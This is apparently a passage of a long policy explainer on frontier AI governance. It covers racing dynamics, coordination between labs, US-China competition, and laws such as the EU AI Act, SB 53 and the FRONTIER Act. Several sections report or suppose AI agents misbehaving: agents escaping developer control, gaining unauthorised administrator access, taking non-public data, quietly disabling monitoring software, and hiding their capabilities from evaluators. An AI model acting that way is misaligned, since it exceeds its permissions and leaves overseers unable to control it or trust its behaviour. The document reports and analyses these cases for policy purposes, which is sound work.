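If the answer is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More enmity makes them less careful because they are more afraid of losing. More rivals also make them less careful. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so its own precautions will probably never matter, but cutting them improves its chances as much as it would with fewer rivals.

The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team can then take precautions up to its lead divided by *e*. If it takes more, the second-place team will gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Two teams that know they are equally capable will therefore undercut each other until neither takes any precautions.

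With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | If nobody knows any team's capability | If everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

The risk can fall as more teams join if each team knows only its own capability and enmity between teams is very low. The best of five teams will probably be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more careful and still win.

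According to the model, reviewers could make the race more dangerous by publishing exactly how close a company's unreleased AI system is to its rival's. They could avoid this by keeping such details confidential until the release. But reviewers who can enforce a minimum standard on every team would greatly reduce the risk. If no team may choose an *s* below 0.9, the chance of disaster can't be higher than 10%. If only one team has to meet the standard, the others can still choose a lower *s*.

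### What if the race isn't winner-take-all?

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which makes second place look much worse than it has been so far. Several companies have sold competing AI systems for years. The assumption would be more realistic if the leader's AI could rapidly build better versions of itself and leave everyone else behind.

Some safety work also makes a better product, because customers don't want an AI agent that ignores their instructions, so precautions don't always slow a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues that companies can compete to be more careful. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company,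 but it is a plausible way for good practices to spread.

Finally, the teams choose their precautions only once and can't make agreements. In Young's model, they meet repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. Suppose a company gets 6 in each round if everyone cooperates, 10 in a round when it cheats, and 2 in every later round as punishment. The company gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one, since (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 1/2.

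Cooperation is therefore hardest when a company thinks the next model will decide the race, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds. The theorem Young uses also assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that everyone can see who cheated, but audits elsewhere in the same model miss a fifth of the cheating they target. So the result shows that cooperation is possible in principle, but gives little indication of how likely it is.

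### Would companies slow down together?

In July 2026, staff and executives at several AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking for the tools to slow automated AI research if necessary. According to The Decoder, the statement said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

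If that is right, companies need penalties as well as reviewers, because a company that knew its rivals had slowed down would take the chance to get ahead. But Lawfare quotes a leading AI company that expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If every company meant this, none would want to cheat, and they would mainly need reliable evidence about each other, which reviewers could provide. Such promises are easy to make when a company doubts that others will ever meet the condition, so it would be unwise to rely on evidence alone.

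In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worryingly in some tests, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models generally followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did less well at resisting attempts to get around their trained-in safeguards.

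These tests show that fierce competitors can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a launch or show its rival an unreleased system.

A later agreement got as far as formal contract talks before the companies abandoned it, according to reporting that Ehsan relays. Nobody has publicly explained why. Ehsan suggests several possible reasons:

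- A rival that tests a model learns where it is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation.
- A written warning from a rival could become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway. Elon Musk said the liability "would be enormous".
- A company that takes part creates such a record, while a company that stays out avoids it.

An independent reviewer would solve much of the first problem because it doesn't sell a competing model, but it wouldn't solve the second, because its warnings could also be used as evidence in court. That may be good for the public, but it gives companies a reason to avoid voluntary review. If the law required every developer to accept review, none could avoid a record of warnings by refusing.

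### Limits with nobody to check them

OpenAI proposed a different solution in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed shared capability limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for OpenAI, complaining that the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

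The limits would depend partly on perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if there were ten equally likely options. A lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but to make their scores comparable, companies would have to use the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into pieces. A company could also make its model look less capable by submitting an older version, so somebody would have to run the same test on the right model at every company.

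OpenAI didn't propose anyone to check whether developers were obeying the limits it wants on AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company also didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without a checker, a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have good reason to cheat too.

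OpenAI published its perplexity scores over time, even though they were competitively sensitive, to help establish a shared measure. Publishing them is useful if it leads to limits that everyone keeps. Otherwise, *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that showing rivals how close they are could make the race worse.

### Would review at home help China?

American law can't make every Chinese developer accept review, so even a rule that treated all American companies equally could reduce the United States' lead. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If the gap is seven months, a four-week delay would leave American companies about six months ahead.

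The true lead may be larger, because Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this. A release delay also wouldn't stop those companies from improving their next models.

Chinese developers partly catch up by learning from American models, including by training on their answers (distillation). ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation removes about half of that lead. If American companies released their models later, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them.

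In a simplified example, a review delays every American release by four weeks. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released American models, Chinese releases would also come four weeks later, and the American lead wouldn't change. If only half of that progress depended on them, the lead would shrink by two weeks. American companies are trying to make distillation harder, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, a release delay will slow Chinese developers less, but they will also find it harder to catch up.

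Stopping or slowing training is riskier for the national lead than scrutiny is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about slowing down, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

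Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If five American companies shared their country's computing power equally and China put all of its own into one project, each American company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, even though the United States as a whole would have nine times as much as China.

It is also hard to say how large a lead would be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination among democracies to limit the rate of progress, and Amodei has warned that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the argument that scrutiny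 would cost the country its lead rules out even a one-week review, and better figures on China can't settle it. People who make this argument should say what lead would satisfy them.

### What an agreement with China would have to verify

China already regulates AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. But the rules don't cover systems that developers don't offer to the public in China, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without triggering these requirements. They also focus heavily on what chatbots tell the public, which is different from checking whether a model could escape its developer's control.

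Scher and colleagues describe the checks that a much stricter agreement would need. They want the United States and China to lead a halt on progress towards superintelligence, with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10^24 calculations, and the authorities must approve and monitor training above 10^22.
- Governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones, using supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.
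- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

These checks are possible because frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips. But some widely available models already exceed the proposed limit, and better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, that it could expose sensitive information, and that it would mean giving up the American lead. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

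An agreement by both countries to review models before release would need far fewer checks, because each could see when the other's companies released a model and ask for the reviewer's report. Internal deployment would be harder to check because neither country could see it from outside. To cover it, they would probably have to use some of the same chip monitoring or let inspectors into laboratories that both governments consider important to national security.

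### Does review protect the biggest companies?

When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. A sound economic argument supports this accusation. A $1 million audit would cost a start-up with $10 million in annual AI sales 10% of its revenue, but would cost Azure only 0.001%. A three-month wait could also bankrupt a start-up with two months' cash.

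Lawmakers could spare small companies most of the burden of review by requiring demanding reviews only for the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. Developers could also pay for the reviews through a common fund, each contributing in proportion to its revenue. At a rate of 0.01%, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay $1,000 and a company with $20 billion would pay $2 million.

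Neither measure fully answers the objection. If everyone waits equally long, the company in front stays in front, which is what reassures it about review. An established company might also help write criteria that suit its own methods. So the rules should let developers use different methods to prove that their systems are safe, and the body that sets the rules shouldn't consist mainly of people from the leading companies.

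### Could cooperation break competition law?

American competition law treats some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If five AI companies agreed to postpone their next models, a court might view the agreement as a safety measure or as an illegal restriction of supply.

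Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of this problem. Even if a court would eventually approve the agreement, companies might avoid it for fear of a long, expensive case. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what coordination on safety the law allows, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

Another article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could go further and create a safe harbour for cooperation that meets set conditions. The conditions could, for example, let companies share evidence of a dangerous behaviour but forbid them to discuss prices or customers.

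OpenAI's proposal for common limits would probably need such protection, because it involves competitors agreeing on how far to develop their products. Independent review needs it much less, because each company can sign its own contract with a reviewer, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with METR, and decide on its own how to respond to the findings. The reviewer would still have to avoid telling one company when another planned to launch a model, since that could help them coordinate without speaking to each other.

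## What can governments and courts require?

AI companies have mostly accepted outside review voluntarily, so they can also narrow or end it. Governments can require it by law, and courts can order a company to change its practices after something has gone wrong. By early December 2026, the EU and California had binding rules for frontier developers, New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect later, and Congress was considering a national bill.

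Most of these rules cover models based on the number of calculations used to train them. Several also set a revenue threshold, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them.

| Law | Who is covered | What is reviewed, and by whom | From when | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations | The company tests its model, and the European Commission can test it too | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A summary of training data, while most safety evidence goes only to the Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
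| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | The company assesses its own risks under its own framework | January 2026 | The framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The company assesses its own risks, and a new state office oversees it | January 2027 | The framework, and annual reports by the state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
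| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Developers above 10^26 calculations, in three tiers by size | Auditors check compliance, and licensed verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate | Not yet law | The framework, model reports and a redacted audit | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### What the European Commission can demand

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the company restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

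The Commission's powers are much stronger than those of METR or Apollo Research, which a company can turn away. A company with $30 billion in revenue that refused the Commission access could face a fine of up to $900 million. But companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale for weeks before officials finish testing it.

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it must normally have independent outside evaluators test its most powerful models. The code makes two exceptions:

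- The company can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any.

Both exceptions are understandable, but they could weaken the rule a lot. A company that wrongly believes its new model resembles an older one may skip the test that would have revealed the difference. And because so few people can do this work, a company might try in good faith to find an evaluator and fail.

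### What the states require

SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish and follow a safety framework. It also requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If they significantly change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to explain why.

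In California, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. A loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically, so it wouldn't have qualified on that ground, but it might have qualified under another, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

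SB 53 requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the reviewers. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The defence would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it might make it harder for people harmed by a wrongly certified model to get compensation. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by auditors.

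### The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers

The federal bill would set up the most demanding system of outside review in the United States. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would work in three tiers:

1. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
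2. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check every year that it complies.
3. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time.

The auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. A company therefore couldn't satisfy the verifier just by following a bad framework.

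The standard verifiers would apply is less reassuring. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. If a private verifier expected the model to save 2,000 lives, the model would seem to meet the standard, and the verifier would be accepting that risk on the public's behalf.

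Developers would also choose their own auditors and verifiers, much as Gujarat's factories did. To limit the damage, the bill would bar a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It would also revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a good enough fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but it works only if somebody eventually discovers that the safeguards were inadequate, which may take years or never happen.

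Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can rewrite a statute. That seems right, though verifiers may also compete to be easy to work with. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

### Forty-five days to stop a model

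Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then impose a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding of danger. The company could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it.

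OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a referral within 72 hours would have left the Secretary more than three weeks to act. But a Critical rating alone wouldn't prove an imminent catastrophe, especially if OpenAI could show that its safeguards worked. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

An order would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from conflicting demands from several agencies, but it leaves the decision to one political appointee. If a Secretary declined to issue an order to avoid upsetting a company or slowing down American AI, no other federal agency could issue one because of that risk.

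### Where the federal bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a wider package of AI bills might get a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

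Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would reportedly require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

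The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. But the November version would let stricter state laws stand. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because different state rules cost companies money, especially smaller ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, criticised an earlier proposal to block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

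Schruers's concern is a good reason to have one reporting form and one set of definitions, but a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring an audit, since only a few very large companies train frontier models. If Congress passed the July version in early 2027, the first federal audits would be due by early 2028, around when Illinois's audits begin, so companies would gain little time.

A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president can't abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, but a court could strike one down if the task force sues.

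### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four layers of checks:

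- Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. A company can therefore hire a reviewer it likes, agree on an easy test and say it has kept its promise. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

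The accord still makes it harder for a signatory to argue that outside audits are unreasonable. The companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI had already backed a requirement for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The accord might also have some indirect legal effect, since a state could sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that outsiders had checked its controls.

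### California takes OpenAI to court

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows what a government can do without a special AI law. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported. He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

California's complaint against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of such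 testing.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

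OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including publishing independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. It could also argue in court that dangerous models need realistic tests, because without them a company would know less about what it was releasing. The state's best answer would be that it objects only to badly isolated tests. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

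The state is seeking court orders, any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, the return of money or property, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation and its business. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead found that the business had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

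Such an order may take a long time. Local governments in California also relied on public nuisance when they sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. A judge can grant a temporary order much sooner, but the state would have to show that it needed one.

Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), from the state attorney general's office. At the end of September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC enforces federal consumer-protection and competition law, and it can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. An inquiry doesn't mean that any of these companies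 broke the law.

### Which employees can safely speak up?

Regulators often depend on a company's employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must regularly update them on the status of their reports.

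SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an engineer who takes a concern to METR has less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general. Lawmakers could fix this by also protecting reports to evaluators who work under an agreement with the company.

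An engineer might also worry about a risk that is less than catastrophic. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw agents quietly disabling monitoring software might not know whether that met the definition. Other California laws protect people who report illegal conduct to the government, but it is hard to ask someone to risk her job on a lawyer's reading of several statutes.

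The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though they mainly help people who work in the EU. In Utah, a bill by Fiefia would have let AI whistleblowers sue. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A federal discussion draft released in June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. Trahan's summary of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, doesn't mention the protections, though they may be in another bill. They would be most useful in the same law as the audits, because auditors who don't know what to look for often need a whistleblower's tip.

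### Testing the rules on three decisions

The rules reach some decisions much better than others:

| Instrument | Releasing a model | Using a model only inside the company | Signing or cancelling an AGI deployment agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, and the Commission can order a recall | Mostly no | No duty to submit the agreement |
| SB 53 | Yes, the company must publish a report | Partly, through the framework and confidential summaries | No duty to submit the agreement |
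| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes, through audits, verifiers and emergency orders | Yes, in the same ways | Only indirectly |
| White House accord | Yes, but voluntarily | Partly, because it covers controls during training | No |
| California's general laws | Yes, usually after harm or deception | Yes, as the OpenAI suit is testing | Possibly, if the agreement is unfair or the companies mislead people about it |

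Suppose a company finishes a model that is very good at hacking. If the company sells the model in Europe and California, it must assess the risks, publish some information and give the European Commission its safety evidence, but it can still choose the release date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could warn the Secretary of Commerce before the release.

Now suppose the company uses the same model only to write its own software. The EU AI Act largely exempts research before a model goes on the market, and its duties aren't meant to cover purely internal uses that don't affect other people's rights or the services a company sells. In California, the company's framework must cover risks from internal use, and the company must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. The summaries give officials some idea of what is happening, but a lot can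 go wrong between them. The FRONTIER Act would go much further by allowing an emergency order to stop internal use within days.

Of the three, the AGI agreement is the hardest for governments and courts to oversee. The EU AI Act and SB 53 were both in force in April 2026, but neither required Microsoft and OpenAI to consult anyone before dropping the AGI terms from their contract. These laws regulate models and the companies that develop them, so companies can decide by contract who will control AGI without triggering a review.

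The FRONTIER Act might reach such a contract in two indirect ways. First, if OpenAI gave Microsoft a new model to sell, it might have to publish a report on that model, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for purposes such as use or copying. But the definition excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which could exempt models that one company gives another for research. Second, a verifier would assess how a company governs itself, and could reasonably ask to see a contract that required the company to deliver every new model within 30 days. The verifier might conclude that the deadline left too little time for safety tests, but Trahan's summary includes no requirement that the company change the contract.

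Governments can examine these partnerships through their competition authorities. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Alphabet to provide information about their deals, and it published a staff report a year later. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Both authorities were concerned with competition, but an agreement could preserve competition and still let two chief executives delete its safety terms in private.

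OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware come closer, because they require the company to give notice of changes that might weaken the attorneys general's oversight. Those conditions bind only OpenAI, but lawmakers could require every frontier developer to give a regulator or licensed verifier any contract that determines who controls AGI at least 60 days before it takes effect.

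### Should a company need permission first?

Under a licensing system, a company would need approval before it released a dangerous model, or perhaps before it trained one. The alternative is to let companies decide, but make them disclose what they know and hold them liable for harm. The two systems differ most when the evidence is unclear, because licensing requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers require the government to justify stopping it.

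Suppose a model passes every safety test, but evaluators can't tell whether it was deliberately hiding what it could do. A licensing authority could refuse approval until somebody found out. The Secretary of Commerce would struggle to show the imminent catastrophe needed for an emergency order, so the company could go ahead. Licensing would delay the model needlessly if it is harmless, but if it is dangerous, an emergency order may come too late.

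The arguments for disclosure and liability are strongest for ordinary models. Disclosure costs little and lets outside researchers find mistakes, while liability lets a court examine harm that has happened instead of guessing. Under licensing, by contrast, officials may know less than the company, favour the firms they deal with most, or refuse anything unusual because nobody will blame them for blocking a useful product.

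Fines may also be too small to deter a very profitable release. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company expecting an extra $500 million a month from releasing a model would earn in less than an hour and a half. Even the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would come to only $300 million over a 30-day month. The bill would also make wilful violations a crime, which is probably a better deterrent because executives would serve any prison sentence themselves, whereas fines can be passed on to shareholders.

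Licensing every model would be excessive, but disclosure and liability aren't enough for a release that could kill millions of people, since neither the company nor its insurer could pay for the damage. The most reasonable compromise is to require prior approval only when an agreed test shows that a model has dangerous capabilities, or when its developer can't rule them out. Astra would have met that condition on 7 August. The authority should have a fixed deadline, so that it couldn't block a model by doing nothing, and should have to publish its reasons for every approval and refusal.

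Requiring approval would still depend on officials being able to judge the evidence, and they might approve a dangerous model because its tests looked good. But the company would have to make its case to officials who could refuse, before the model could harm anyone outside the company.
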